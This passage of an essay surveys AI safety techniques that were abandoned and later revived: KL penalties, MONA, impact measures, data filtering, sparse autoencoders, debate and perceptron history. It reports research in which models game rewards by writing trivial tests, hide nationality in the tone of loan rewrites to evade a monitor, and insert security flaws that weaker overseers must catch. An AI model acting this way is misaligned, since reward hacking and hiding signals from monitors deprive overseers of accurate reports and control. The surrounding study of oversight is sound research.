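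Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Like a quantiliser, the penalty starts from a familiar distribution and shifts it towards higher scores, but it lacks the quantiliser's fixed limit on how much more likely an answer can become.

Suppose β is 0.1, ordinary answers have a reward of 0, and one disastrous answer has an old probability of one in a million and an undeserved reward of 1. Its new probability is about 2.2%, because exp(1/0.1) is about 22,000. If the undeserved reward is 2, the new probability is 99.8%. A 0.01-quantiliser would keep the probability to at most 0.01% in both cases, because it uses only the ranking of the answers, not the size of their rewards.

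The KL penalty limits an average, whereas a quantiliser limits every probability separately. A 0.01-quantiliser has a KL of at most ln 100, or about 4.6. Another model with the same KL could give a one-in-a-million answer 38% of the time and otherwise behave normally. A KL limit can keep rare disasters rare, but it has to be much tighter than the comparison with quantilisers suggests.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that for some rewards, even a very small KL doesn't guarantee that a higher reward means more useful answers. This happens when the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are rare but not rare enough. If an error of 1,000 has a probability of one in a million, a model that makes it 1% of the time gains about 10 in average reward, with a KL of only 0.08. If an error of a million has a probability of one in a trillion,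 the model can gain the same 10 by making it once in 100,000 answers, with a KL of 0.00015. In the limit, the reward is very high but the answers are no more useful than before.

The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested mostly seemed to have light tails, so this may not be a problem in today's chatbots. The penalty does allow good results if the errors are light-tailed and unrelated to real quality, but the team doubts that errors are unrelated to quality in practice.

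A different weakness affects quantilisers too, because the starting model only imitates people. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) point out that a good imitator can't rule out much in unfamiliar situations. If people would never do something but the imitator gives it a probability of one in a thousand, a 0.01-quantiliser may do it one time in ten. They prove that whenever something simple happens for the first time, an agent can get near-maximal reward while keeping a small KL from an idealised imitator, however safe the people it learned from. More training data helps extremely slowly. A language model they trained with a KL penalty behaved badly but not catastrophically. They propose an imitator that asks for help when unsure, but nobody can yet build a practical version.

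So the KL penalty revives the idea behind the quantiliser but not the guarantee, which was the main reason to want one.

### An accidental revival can end by accident

According to the same forum reply, developers mostly adopted the penalty because models produced gibberish without it, not because they were worried about alignment, so they might weaken or remove it without noticing that they were losing a safeguard.

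Developers can weaken the KL penalty by training in stages and measuring KL from the end of the previous stage, which is called resetting the reference. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that, if each stage reaches its optimum, stage i produces the same model as a single run with a penalty of β / i. In the example above, the probability of the disastrous answer with an undeserved reward of 1 would rise from one in a million to 2.2% after the first stage and 99.8% after the second. Still, resets worked better than reducing β in the paper's experiments, apparently because each stage stays close to answers that the reward model scores accurately.

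Other developers have removed the penalty altogether. Lambert lists the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi among those trained without it. His own team found that a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and set β to zero. These developers still limit how far the model drifts during training, but they measure drift from the version that generated the latest answers, not from the original model. Many of their rewards come from automatic checks, such as whether a program runs correctly, and these checks are harder to exploit than a reward model.

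*ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains models to write database queries, keeps a small penalty for the first 80 steps and then removes it. Without the early penalty, the model's outputs lost most of their variety within 40 steps. The penalty is there to help the model learn, so a developer who uses it for that purpose has no reason to keep it afterwards.

### Myopia and MONA

The forum commenter claimed that myopia was a second accidental revival. A myopic system learns only from its immediate reward, so training doesn't reinforce actions for their later benefits. Chatbot training often has this effect because it treats each reply as a separate episode. The commenter wasn't sure that companies still trained chatbots this way, and a coding agent may now take dozens of actions before it replies.

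Google DeepMind researchers revived myopia on purpose. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, combined short-sighted training with far-sighted approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards a step for everything that follows from it:

value of a step = reward now + all later rewards

MONA leaves out the later rewards and adds an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be:

value of a step = reward now + approval

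One experiment had a language model write tests for a program and then write the program. Suppose that thorough and trivial tests both earn 0.9 for being correct, and that the program then scores 0.6 on thorough tests and 1.0 on trivial ones. Ordinary training rewards the total, which is 1.5 with thorough tests and 1.9 with trivial ones, so the model learns to write trivial tests. MONA rewards the tests separately from the program, so both kinds earn 0.9, and even slight approval for thoroughness makes thorough tests score higher. In the real experiment, the model given ordinary training did learn to write trivial tests. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward but wrote better programs, as judged by separate tests.

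In another experiment, a model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then decided on each loan from the rewritten version. The team built the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the right decision. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its rewrites. It described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and a monitor that looked for mentions of nationality didn't detect this. With MONA, nationality had no effect on the decisions. A third experiment, in a simple grid world where the cheat was to block a camera, had similar results.

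The approval in MONA must come from judgement rather than results. When the team based approval on what a frozen copy of the model did next, the hidden signals in the loan summaries returned. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduces the grid-world test and takes up the open question of how much approval can depend on outcomes before MONA turns back into ordinary reinforcement learning.

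MONA also can't stop a cheat that takes only one step, such as a program that simply stores the expected answers, and it gives up good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues therefore don't recommend it for today's systems, but present it as preparation for much more capable ones. Researchers are studying myopia again, but there is little evidence that anyone deliberately uses it in a product.

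### Impact measures with a new purpose

Impact measures had sceptics even while people were working on them. *best reasons for pessimism about impact measures* quotes Oliver Habryka, a grantmaker who recommended funding the researcher Alex Turner but thought Turner's work on impact measures was very unlikely to bring much progress on the core problems of alignment.

Turner and colleagues developed attainable utility preservation (AUP), which gives an agent a set of extra goals and measures how much each action would change its ability to achieve them:

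score = reward − λ × total change, compared with doing nothing

Smashing a machine, for example, would make many goals harder to achieve, so it would get a large penalty. The extra goals don't have to matter to anyone. But the method requires calculating how well the agent could pursue every goal, and offers no principled way to choose λ.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, kept the form of the penalty and replaced the extra goals with overseers, such as weaker AI models that score each proposed action. The penalty is the total difference between their scores for an action and their scores for a cautious default. The method also adjusts λ after every action:

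new λ = old λ + step size × (harm − target rate)

With a target of 5% and a step size of 0.3, a harmful action (harm = 1) raises λ by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015, so one harmful action balances 19 harmless ones, a rate of 5%. The paper proves that the long-run rate of harmful actions will not exceed the target, whatever situations arise, as long as the default is safe and the system gets feedback on whether each action did harm.

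In the main test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three fixes for each of 300 software problems. The fix that took the most work had a 50% chance of containing a security flaw that the team had told the model to insert. Ten copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, each shown only a few files from the project, scored the fixes.

| Method | Flawed fixes used | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the cautious default | 0.0% | 12.0% |
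| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target of 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method came close to its targets, but this doesn't show that the overseers could recognise flawed fixes. A developer could ignore the overseers, use the most thorough fix on a random 17.6% of problems and the default on the rest. That would also lead to 9.7% flawed fixes and solve 15.0% of the problems on average. The overseers' contribution at that target was therefore about one extra problem in 300, and it was not much larger at the other targets. However, the random method requires knowing the rate of flaws in advance, whereas the calibrated one adapts when the rate changes.

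The overseers seem to have helped more in a text adventure with moral choices. With a target of 15%, the rate of ethical violations fell from 21.5% to 12.7%, and the agent earned about as much reward as without oversight. Randomly mixing its choices with the default would have reduced that reward by roughly a sixth.

The penalty no longer measures impact on the world. An action that would do enormous damage may get no penalty if none of the overseers notices the danger. The formula also counts differences in either direction, so it penalizes an action that they all consider better than the default. Overman and Bayati also warn that controlling a long-run average is not well suited to very rare catastrophes, which were among the main reasons for wanting impact measures.

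### Data filtering and influence functions

Data filtering removes harmful text before a model trains on it. In 2021 Johannes Welbl and colleagues at DeepMind found that filtering out toxic text also made models worse at handling text about marginalised groups and text in their dialects. Much safety work then concentrated on correcting models after their initial training. Filtering returned to prominence in 2025, when Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed text relevant to biological weapons from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models kept their general abilities and resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training meant to teach them the missing knowledge. They could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt.

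Filtering lost attention among researchers, but developers never entirely stopped using it. OpenAI's open models of August 2025, for example, reused filters from GPT-4o, released in 2024.

Influence functions estimate how a model's behaviour would change if one training example counted for slightly more or less. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied them to neural networks in 2017. In 2020 Samyadeep Basu and colleagues found that the estimates were often wrong for deep networks. Juhan Bae and colleagues argued in 2022 that much of the apparent error came from wrongly comparing the estimates with the results of retraining without the example. The estimates matched those results poorly, but matched the effect of a smaller adjustment to the already trained model well. In 2023 Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic revived the technique to estimate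 the effect of this smaller adjustment, using an approximation that needed less computation, and applied it to language models with up to 52 billion parameters.

### Defensive distillation, saliency maps and CIRL

Defensive distillation was dropped and has not been revived. Nicolas Papernot and colleagues proposed it in 2015 as a defence against images altered to fool a classifier. One network learns to classify images, and a second learns to copy the first one's probabilities instead of the plain labels. In one test, this cut an attack's success rate from 95% to under 0.5%. But the method mainly worked by making the gradients that attackers use to choose their alterations too small to use. Carlini and Wagner adjusted the calculation to recover the gradients, and their attack succeeded every time. Distillation is still a common way to make models smaller.

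Saliency maps highlight the pixels that most affect an image network's answer. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced networks' trained weights with random ones and found that some popular methods still produced much the same maps, so those maps revealed little about what the networks had learned. Simpler methods passed the test. Interpretability researchers now use closely related calculations, usually called "attribution", to estimate how much each component inside a language model affects its output.

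Work on CIRL continues on a small scale, mostly under the name "assistance games". In 2025 Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant to help people build houses in the computer game *Minecraft*. The assistant wasn't told what they were building, and there were more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, far more than in earlier experiments. The objection from the forum still applies, because an assistant with a wrong model of how people reveal their wishes can learn the wrong goal.

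Researchers have also continued to work on microscope AI without using the name. In 2023 Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero, a system that had learned the game by playing against itself, and taught them to four grandmasters.

### Why nobody can calculate a rate of return

The table sorts these techniques by what has happened to them so far. "Renamed" includes cases where only part of the idea survived.

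| Technique | Status | What returned |
|---|---|---|
| Myopia | Revived | Short-sighted training with an overseer's approval |
| Impact measures | Revived | The penalty, with overseers' scores in place of extra goals |
| Data filtering | Revived | Much the same method, aimed at weapons knowledge |
| Influence functions | Revived | Cheaper estimates that answer a narrower question |
| Quantilisers | Renamed | The KL penalty, without the guarantee |
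| CIRL | Renamed | Assistance games |
| Saliency maps | Renamed | Attribution inside the network |
| Microscope AI | Renamed | Extracting concepts from trained models |
| Defensive distillation | Still dropped | Nothing, as a defence |
| Market making | Still dropped | Little beyond the original proposal |
| STEM AI | Still dropped | Support from individuals, but no major project |

Eight of the eleven techniques returned in some form, but this doesn't show that about 70% of dropped techniques come back. The count depends heavily on what qualifies as a revival. If a revival must be much the same method and be used in a product, data filtering is the only clear case. Anyone who thinks the KL penalty is too different from a quantiliser would also count that technique as not revived.

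The larger problem is that people are more likely to remember a dropped technique if it was later revived. Suppose researchers dropped 100 techniques and later revived 20. If people remember 90% of the revived ones but only 10% of the rest, they will list 18 revived techniques and 8 that stayed dropped. The revival rate on their list will be 69%, when the true rate is 20%. The forum's list started with ideas that somebody thought were dead, which reduces this bias, but an idea has to be fairly famous for anyone to notice that it was dropped.

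Nobody keeps the record of dropped projects that would correct this. Surveys of alignment research mostly list active projects, so a project tends to disappear from them when it ends. Someone could build the record from old surveys by taking every project listed in 2023, when nobody knew which would last, and checking every few years which had stopped, why, and whether anyone had revived them.

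## What makes researchers drop a technique?

Researchers seldom publish a full account of why they stopped working on a technique. The cases so far suggest six causes: a counterexample or proof showed that the technique fails, it required too many resources, a simpler baseline beat it, its preconditions weren't met, the people involved left, or researchers had a better use for the same effort. Several causes often apply at once, so it helps to know what evidence would point to each.

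### Six causes and the evidence for them

A counterexample or proof shows that a technique cannot do what its supporters wanted, at least under some conditions. Carlini and Wagner's attack on defensive distillation is a clear case. If a counterexample caused researchers to stop, they should have stopped only after learning of it, and some should return once the problem is fixed. Influence functions fit this pattern, because interest revived after researchers explained most of the apparent errors.

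Other techniques work but need too much computation, reduce accuracy too much or make the model refuse too many harmless requests. People will keep using such a technique where these drawbacks are acceptable, and its use will spread as they shrink. Anthropic's classifier guards, for example, became a main defence once they refused far fewer harmless requests.

A comparison with a simpler baseline is only as reliable as the baseline, because almost any new method looks impressive beside a badly tuned old one. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) at first looked promising for spotting accidental patterns and poor-quality data, but that simple methods did about as well. A post about the same work, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, describes how good results repeatedly "initially tricked" the team, then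 disappeared when it tried hard to find a strong baseline. The team had wanted SAEs to win, which makes its conclusion more convincing.

Some techniques need something that does not exist yet. Debate needed models that could argue, so in 2018 its inventors had to test it with agents that revealed pixels of an image. Researchers can easily mistake a missing prerequisite like this for a flaw in the technique, but the two cause different failures. An honest debater that is too weak loses debates it should win easily, and it improves as models improve. Obfuscated arguments are a more serious problem because they defeated skilled people, and a more capable dishonest debater would presumably build better ones.

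When a project ends because people leave, the only evidence may be that updates stop, as with EleutherAI's project on alignment assistants. It is easier to tell when a team has dropped a technique for more useful work, because the team usually names that work and may say what would make it return to the technique.

### What had changed when they returned

The table gives the main reason for each technique's decline and what had changed by the time researchers revived it. A flaw is "repaired" if someone removed it and "tolerable" if it now does less harm, perhaps because another safeguard compensates for it. It is "accepted" if it is about as bad as before and people use the technique anyway.

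| Technique | Main reason for the decline | What changed | The flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Counterexample: new kinds of attack got through | Cheaper searches, AI attackers and other safeguards around the model | Tolerable |
| Sparse activations | Counterexample: neurons stayed confusing even without overlap | OpenAI limited the connections instead, in small models built for study | Partly repaired, at a high cost |
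| Sparse autoencoders | Baseline: linear probes did better | Investigators used them to suggest explanations, not to settle them | Accepted |
| Debate | Counterexample: obfuscated arguments | New protocols | Repaired for stable arguments only |
| Classifier guards | Counterexample and price: attackers evaded them, and they blocked harmless use | Cheap probes, and a narrower aim of stopping universal jailbreaks | Tolerable |
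| Reward-model ensembles | Counterexample: the members shared mistakes | Separate pretraining and more cautious ways to combine scores | Partly repaired |
| Data filtering | Price: models got worse at text about marginalised groups | Developers removed one narrow subject instead | Tolerable |
| Influence functions | Counterexample: the estimates looked wrong | Researchers estimated an easier quantity | Repaired by changing the question |
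| Quantilisers | Missing precondition: nobody had a good way to train one | The KL penalty did a similar job | Loss of the guarantee accepted |

Nobody completely removed the flaw while keeping the original aim in any of the nine cases, though debate comes closest. More often, people settled for a less ambitious aim, as they did with classifier guards.

SAEs still have this flaw. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested them on artificial data with known features. The SAEs recovered only 9% of those features.

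### Cases that fit two causes

Google DeepMind based its decision about SAEs on several poor results. The post that announced it led with a test that linear probes won, but Smith and colleagues called these results disheartening and "not enough to pivot on their own". Other teams had also had poor results when they used SAEs to remove knowledge from models or to steer them. Smith and colleagues reasoned that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find tasks where they beat the alternatives. The field's large investment had made most sense when it seemed possible that SAEs would transform the rest of interpretability.

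Some invented numbers show how a team can reach this decision without thinking the technique useless. Suppose that a technique is worth 100 if it transforms the field and 5 if it is merely a handy tool, and that the chance of a transformation is 20%. Its expected value is

0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 5 = 24

If the chance falls to 2%, the value falls to 0.02 × 100 + 0.98 × 5 = 6.9. A team with another project worth 10 should now switch, although the technique works as well as before.

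More than one cause could also explain why researchers dropped debate. Barnes and Christiano published a serious flaw in it, but they also had another approach they wanted to try, and the models of 2020 were too weak to play the debate game properly. Irving knew about the same flaw and kept working on debate, so the flaw alone can't explain why others stopped.

Published explanations of why researchers dropped a technique probably overemphasize its flaws. A researcher can write a paper about a counterexample, but few people write one about an expired grant or a new job. Someone has to interview the researchers to find the more likely reasons, as the sociologist Mikel Olazaran did for neural networks.

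### The perceptron and the book that supposedly killed it

In the usual story, Minsky and Papert proved in their 1969 book *Perceptrons* that a perceptron cannot compute exclusive-or, and researchers gave up on neural networks. The proof for a single unit is short. Suppose the unit turns on when

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > t

where x₁ and x₂ are the inputs (0 or 1), w₁ and w₂ the weights, and t a threshold. Each input must turn the unit on by itself, so w₁ > t and w₂ > t. With no input the unit must stay off, so t is at least 0. But then w₁ + w₂ is greater than 2t, and therefore greater than t, so the unit wrongly turns on when both inputs are 1.

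One extra unit solves the problem. It turns on only when both inputs are 1, and then subtracts 2 from the output unit's total. If each input has a weight of 1 and the threshold is 0.5, the total is 0 with neither input on, 1 with one on and 0 with both on.

Researchers knew the limits of single-layer networks well before 1969. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) cites a 1961 review that used exclusive-or to illustrate these limits and described extra layers as the most attractive remedy. But nobody had a reliable rule for training the extra layers. Frank Rosenblatt, who invented the perceptron, included the lack of such a rule in a list of 15 problems he published in 1962.

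Olazaran interviewed many of the people involved and found that two of the three main American groups had left the field before the book appeared. At Stanford University, Bernard Widrow's group had "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded" in training several layers. The rule it had invented for single layers was working very well in antennas that learned to ignore jamming, and by about 1966 the group had switched to that work. A second group, at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), had the same technical trouble and was running out of money. It started building a mobile robot, Shakey, and hired a former student of Minsky's to teach the group LISP, the main programming language of symbolic AI.

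Rosenblatt carried on with support from the US Office of Naval Research, which could typically give $40,000 or $50,000. The Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, could give hundreds of thousands or even millions, but it had chosen to fund symbolic AI. Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971.

Minsky and Papert's book therefore can't be the main reason that Widrow and the SRI group left. The two had been making many of its arguments for years, though, and Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, thinks these had already done damage. The book better explains why so few people came back. Its proofs covered only single-layer perceptrons. For networks with more layers, Minsky and Papert offered an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", and called testing it an important research problem. Olazaran argues that people still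 read the book as a verdict on the whole approach because symbolic AI was becoming an established field, with its own funding and authority.

In his essay *One AI or Many?* (Daily Papert), Seymour Papert poked fun at the standard history of neural networks, calling it a "romantic story" with echoes of a fairy tale. But he also acknowledged that he and Marvin Minsky wrote *Perceptrons* partly because they thought neural network research was wasting money and energy.

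Paul Werbos worked out a form of backpropagation in the early 1970s as a doctoral student at Harvard. By Werbos's account, Minsky dismissed it and the thesis committee said it was not enough for a doctorate, so Werbos applied the method to predicting nationalism instead. Minsky remembered the idea and told Olazaran that it had not seemed practical because it learned slowly and could get stuck on a poor solution.

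Multilayer networks returned in the 1980s. Geoffrey Hinton and James Anderson organised a small meeting in California in 1979 for researchers who had been working on similar problems with little contact. In 1985 Hinton and two colleagues published a way to train a network with several layers, and in 1986 David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams made backpropagation famous. By then symbolic AI was working poorly for speech and pattern recognition, which gave neural network researchers an opportunity.

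Olazaran holds that Minsky and Papert's arguments were not intrinsically superior, and that their side won by gathering more powerful allies. The interviews, which took place some 20 years after the events, suggest a less radical explanation. Researchers had good reason to leave the field after three capable groups failed to solve the same problem, and the field revived when somebody offered a solution that others took up. But Werbos had much the same solution more than a decade earlier, so allies clearly mattered too.

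### How much does hardware explain?

Hooker attributes the long delay in accepting deep networks largely to unsuitable hardware. This explains the timing of the 2010s revival better than that of the 1980s revival. The large image networks of 2012 needed graphics chips, but Papert told Olazaran that the 1986 experiments were small enough that anyone could have run them in the 1960s.

A commenter on the online essay *the perceptron controversy* made a similar point about TD-Gammon, a backgammon program of the 1990s that took about 2 × 10¹³ operations to train. Suppose that a 1960s machine stored 10,000 weights in magnetic memory and updated each of them 10,000 times a second. It would perform 10⁸ operations a second, so the training would take

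2 × 10¹³ / 10⁸ = 200,000 seconds

or a little over two days. Nobody built such a machine, and a computer engineer in the same discussion thought that special hardware would have been unavoidably expensive, for tasks with little practical use. Even so, a lack of computing power does not seem to be what kept small multilayer networks from being tried.

Hardware explains even less of the history of safety techniques. In a hardware lottery, the available chips favour one method over its rivals. A chip that speeds up every method equally doesn't change their relative demands, so if adversarial training takes nine times as much computation as ordinary training, it still does on a chip that is twice as fast. No chip can fix obfuscated arguments or make the members of an ensemble fail on different inputs. More computing power did help debate by making it possible to train models that can argue, which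 debate had lacked, but debate had not lost to a rival that suited the chips better.

OpenAI's weight-sparse models are the best candidate for a hardware lottery. If 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, a matrix of a million weights requires only 1,000 useful multiplications for each input, but standard software on a graphics chip performs all million, including those by zero. Hooker noted in 2020 that chips could not take advantage of scattered zeros, but expected manufacturers to fix this because sparsity also makes commercial networks smaller. A chip that skipped the zeros could remove some of the 100- to 1,000-fold increase in compute that weight-sparse models require. It would not solve OpenAI's other problem of keeping larger models interpretable.

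Safety researchers are unlikely to get a chip designed for their techniques. Hooker estimated that developing a chip costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years, so manufacturers want a lasting commercial use for it. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) is more hopeful, and recommends writing algorithms for sparse hardware before it is widely available, partly to create a market for it. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) points out that hardware lotteries also help by concentrating effort on ideas that researchers can make work now.

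### Why dropping a technique may be sensible

Marvin Denicoff, who funded research at the Office of Naval Research in Rosenblatt's time, similarly defended moving funding to other work. He told Olazaran that any programme makes 80 or 90% of its progress within a few years, after which progress is slow and difficult. Researchers had often told Denicoff that one more year or another million dollars would have been enough.

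A funder has an interest in believing this, and the percentages are a guess. But the people who left neural networks did well elsewhere. Engineers used Widrow's learning rule in modems and in devices that remove echoes from telephone lines, and the SRI group became a leader in robotics. If they had stayed, they might have spent another decade stuck on the same problem.

A later revival does not prove that dropping the technique was a mistake. Suppose researchers drop 50 techniques that each have a 10% chance of success, and instead work on equally valuable projects that each have a 30% chance. Each decision is sensible, but about five of the dropped techniques would have worked, and if somebody revives them, the original decisions will look foolish. A revival may also depend on something that was not available earlier, such as language models that can argue.

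Smith and colleagues made this kind of decision about SAEs, but could imagine returning to them for a particularly important and tractable project, or if others made significant progress on the core problems. They also warned that it is extremely hard to tell a fundamental flaw from a fixable one. The 9% result Korznikov and colleagues published almost a year later suggests that they were right not to expect a quick fix.

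This defence is weaker when nearly everyone leaves. If 90 of the 100 people working on a technique move on, the other ten can still notice when conditions change. Irving, for example, stayed with debate and helped to repair it. A few researchers, many of them in Europe and Japan, kept working on neural networks in the 1970s, but in the United States Werbos could hardly interest anyone in backpropagation. Widrow had good reasons to leave the field, but it is harder to defend turning away Werbos, who had an answer to the field's main problem.

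## How should a partial negative result be read?

A partial negative result is evidence that a method fell short in a test, but not that it cannot work. After such results, Google DeepMind's team gave sparse autoencoders (SAEs) a lower priority without thinking them useless, and Redwood Research stayed enthusiastic about adversarial training even though its injury classifier had failed. A partial negative result may bear on whether the method does what its inventors promised, whether it is useful now, and whether anyone should keep working on it. The answers to these questions often differ. For example, classifier guards are useful although they have never caught every attack, and debate was worth studying in 2018 although it had no practical use then.

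### Accepting a method and pursuing it

The philosopher Larry Laudan separated two of these questions in *Progress and Its Problems* (1977). Accepting a theory means treating it as if it were true, while pursuing it only means working on it. Laudan thought scientists should accept the theory that has solved the most important problems so far, but may reasonably pursue whichever one has been solving problems fastest. For example, John Dalton's atomic theory attracted chemists in the early 1800s mainly because of its promise, since it had not yet achieved much.

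Laudan's distinction between accepting an approach and pursuing it explains how a team can prefer linear probes for detecting harmful prompts and still think somebody should study SAEs. His rule for pursuit is harder to apply, because the rate of progress depends on which problems count. In 2024, SAEs improved quickly at reconstructing a model's activations from few features, but much more slowly at beating simpler tools on a practical task.

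Imre Lakatos, another philosopher of science, proposed a test for this in 1970. He described a research programme as a core of assumptions that its supporters won't give up, surrounded by others that they adjust when something goes wrong. The programme is progressive if the adjustments lead to new predictions and some of these come true. It is degenerating if the adjustments only explain away failures.

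One of Lakatos's examples was itself dropped and revived. In 1815 the chemist William Prout suggested that the atomic weight of every element is a whole-number multiple of hydrogen's. Chlorine's turned out to be about 35.5. Prout's supporters blamed impure samples, but purifying the chlorine didn't help, and most chemists gave up on the idea. A century later, physicists found that chlorine is a mixture of two kinds of atom, about three-quarters weighing close to 35 and a quarter close to 37, so the samples had been impure in a way that no chemical method of the time could fix.

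Because of cases like this, Lakatos allowed people to stay with a degenerating programme as long as they were honest about its record. Paul Feyerabend objected that nobody can use a standard with no time limit to decide when to stop. The objection is fair, but the standard is still useful for spotting trouble. The gated, JumpReLU and TopK designs repaired a real flaw in SAEs, but the hope that SAE features would then generalise better to unfamiliar prompts failed in Google DeepMind's test, which is a sign of degeneration. The jailbreak defence of February 2026 worked against attacks it had not learned from, which is a sign of progress.

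### How much should one failure count?

Suppose a method has a 50% chance of being useful. A test of it is hard, so it fails 60% of the time even if the method is useful, and 95% of the time if it isn't. Out of 200 such methods, 100 are useful and 60 of those fail, while 95 of the 100 useless ones fail. After one failure, the chance that the method is useful is therefore

60 / (60 + 95) ≈ 39%

Of 100 useful methods, about 21.6 would fail three independent tests (100 × 0.6³), as would about 85.7 of 100 useless ones (100 × 0.95³). A method that fails all three therefore has about a 20% chance of being useful.

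The calculation changes if the failures have a shared cause. Suppose half of the useful methods fail every test because all the teams used the same defective software, and the other half fail each test only 20% of the time. On any one test, 60 of the 100 useful methods still fail. But about 50.4 of them now fail all three, so the second and third failures add almost no evidence, and the chance of usefulness falls only to 37%.

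A failure is strong evidence against a method only if a useful method would probably have passed. If useful methods pass a test 95% of the time, a useful method has only a 5% chance of failing it. Researchers can help readers by estimating this pass rate before they run the test, because afterwards they may be tempted to call the test too hard if they liked the method, or fair if they didn't.

A pass counts for more than a failure in this example, because a useless method passes only 5% of the time. A single pass after three independent failures would raise the chance that the method works from 20% to 67%.

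### When a 20% chance is enough

Whether to continue a project with a 20% chance of success depends on what the work costs and what success is worth. If success is worth 100, the average return is 20. A project that costs 10 is then worth continuing, unless the same people could do something better, while one that costs 30 loses 10 on average.

A team can still run a small pilot before deciding on the full project. Suppose the pilot costs 2 and is as hard to pass as the earlier tests. It has a 12% chance of succeeding, and if it does, the method has a 67% chance of being useful. The full project would then have an expected return of about 67 for a cost of 30, a net gain of about 36.7. A 12% chance of that gain is worth about 4.4, which is more than the pilot costs, so the team should run the pilot and stop if it fails.

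The answer also depends on how many people are already working on the method. A 20% chance of success may justify a group of five but not a hundred, because later arrivals mostly repeat or slightly extend the others' work.

### How Google DeepMind reasoned about SAEs

Smith and colleagues treated the three questions separately when they explained their decision. The most ambitious hope for SAEs was that they would find the true concepts a model uses. The team thought current SAEs were far from this and was not sure that such concepts exist. Weak activations of a feature often don't fit its description. Features also show absorption, in which a general feature fails to activate on some inputs because a more specific feature covers them. For instance, a feature for words beginning with S may not activate on "short" because another feature already represents that word.

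An SAE could fall short of that promise and still help people understand a model well enough to find out, say, whether it is faking good behaviour. The team reasoned that a tool with that potential should already make something new possible. So it looked for an objectively measurable task that people outside interpretability cared about and where SAEs seemed likely to have an advantage. The team would have been encouraged even if SAEs had only come close to the simpler method, as long as they worked in a clearly different way.

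They did not come close enough, but the team gave more weight to the repeated failures other groups had reported than to its own experiment. Most of the successes that included a proper comparison involved narrow settings or simple concepts, such as whether a text is a regular expression (a pattern for searching text).

The failures were not fully independent. The groups that tested SAEs for probing and steering relied mainly on Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's own collection of SAEs, so a defect in that collection could have affected all of their results. In the example above, the correct figure would then lie between 20% and 37%. Korznikov and colleagues used artificial data and newly trained SAEs, so their poor result can't have come from a defect in Gemma Scope.

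The test by Smith and colleagues was also less decisive than it first seemed. They later became less confident in their reason for expecting sparse probes to do better on unfamiliar prompts. If that reason is wrong, even a good SAE could easily have failed the test.

Since the team couldn't tell which flaws were fixable, it recommended research that would help to find out. It wanted less effort spent on the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction, and more on finding the cause of a known flaw and checking whether a change removes it. Its example was Matryoshka SAEs, which substantially reduced absorption by training small dictionaries of features inside larger ones. The team also suggested looking for cheaper ways to train SAEs of acceptable quality. It thought the field had probably invested too much in SAEs, but that they still deserved some work.

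### Advice on choosing and stopping

Researchers call the ability to make such decisions well "research taste". LessWrong's *Research Taste* describes it as an intuition for which lines of inquiry will be productive. Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the Google DeepMind post, compares acquiring taste to training a neural network, which needs many examples with feedback. A researcher may find out within hours whether an experiment was a good idea, but can wait months or years to find out whether a whole project was. To make up for this slow feedback, Nanda suggests learning from a mentor's experience by predicting what the mentor will say about an idea before asking, then studying how the answer differs from the prediction.

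Nanda advises newcomers to interpretability to work in sprints of one or two weeks, review each one, and move on unless the project is going well. Setting the review date in advance helps because people who have already put months into an idea find it hard to judge it fairly.

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, approaches the problem as one of ordering. In the essay *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process*, Steinhardt recommends starting with the parts of a project that are most likely to fail for the time they take. Suppose a project needs a large dataset, which takes ten weeks to build and has a 90% chance of working out, and a new algorithm, which takes two weeks and has a 40% chance. Starting with the dataset, the team spends an average of

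10 + 0.9 × 2 = 11.8 weeks

before it finishes or gives up. Starting with the algorithm, it spends 2 + 0.4 × 10 = 6 weeks. The chance of success is 36% either way, but the second order lets the team abandon a bad project in about half the time.

Testing a method's ceiling, the best result it could achieve if everything else went perfectly, can be even quicker. Google DeepMind did this with a dense probe on the SAE's reconstructions. The probe's lower score meant that choosing features more cleverly could not have closed the whole gap.

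This advice suits individual projects better than whole fields, because someone who drops a two-week project too early loses very little.

### Do experienced researchers agree?

If taste is a real skill, people who have it should often agree. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a paper from Anthropic's fellowship programme, tested whether they do, and then whether AI models share the researchers' judgement.

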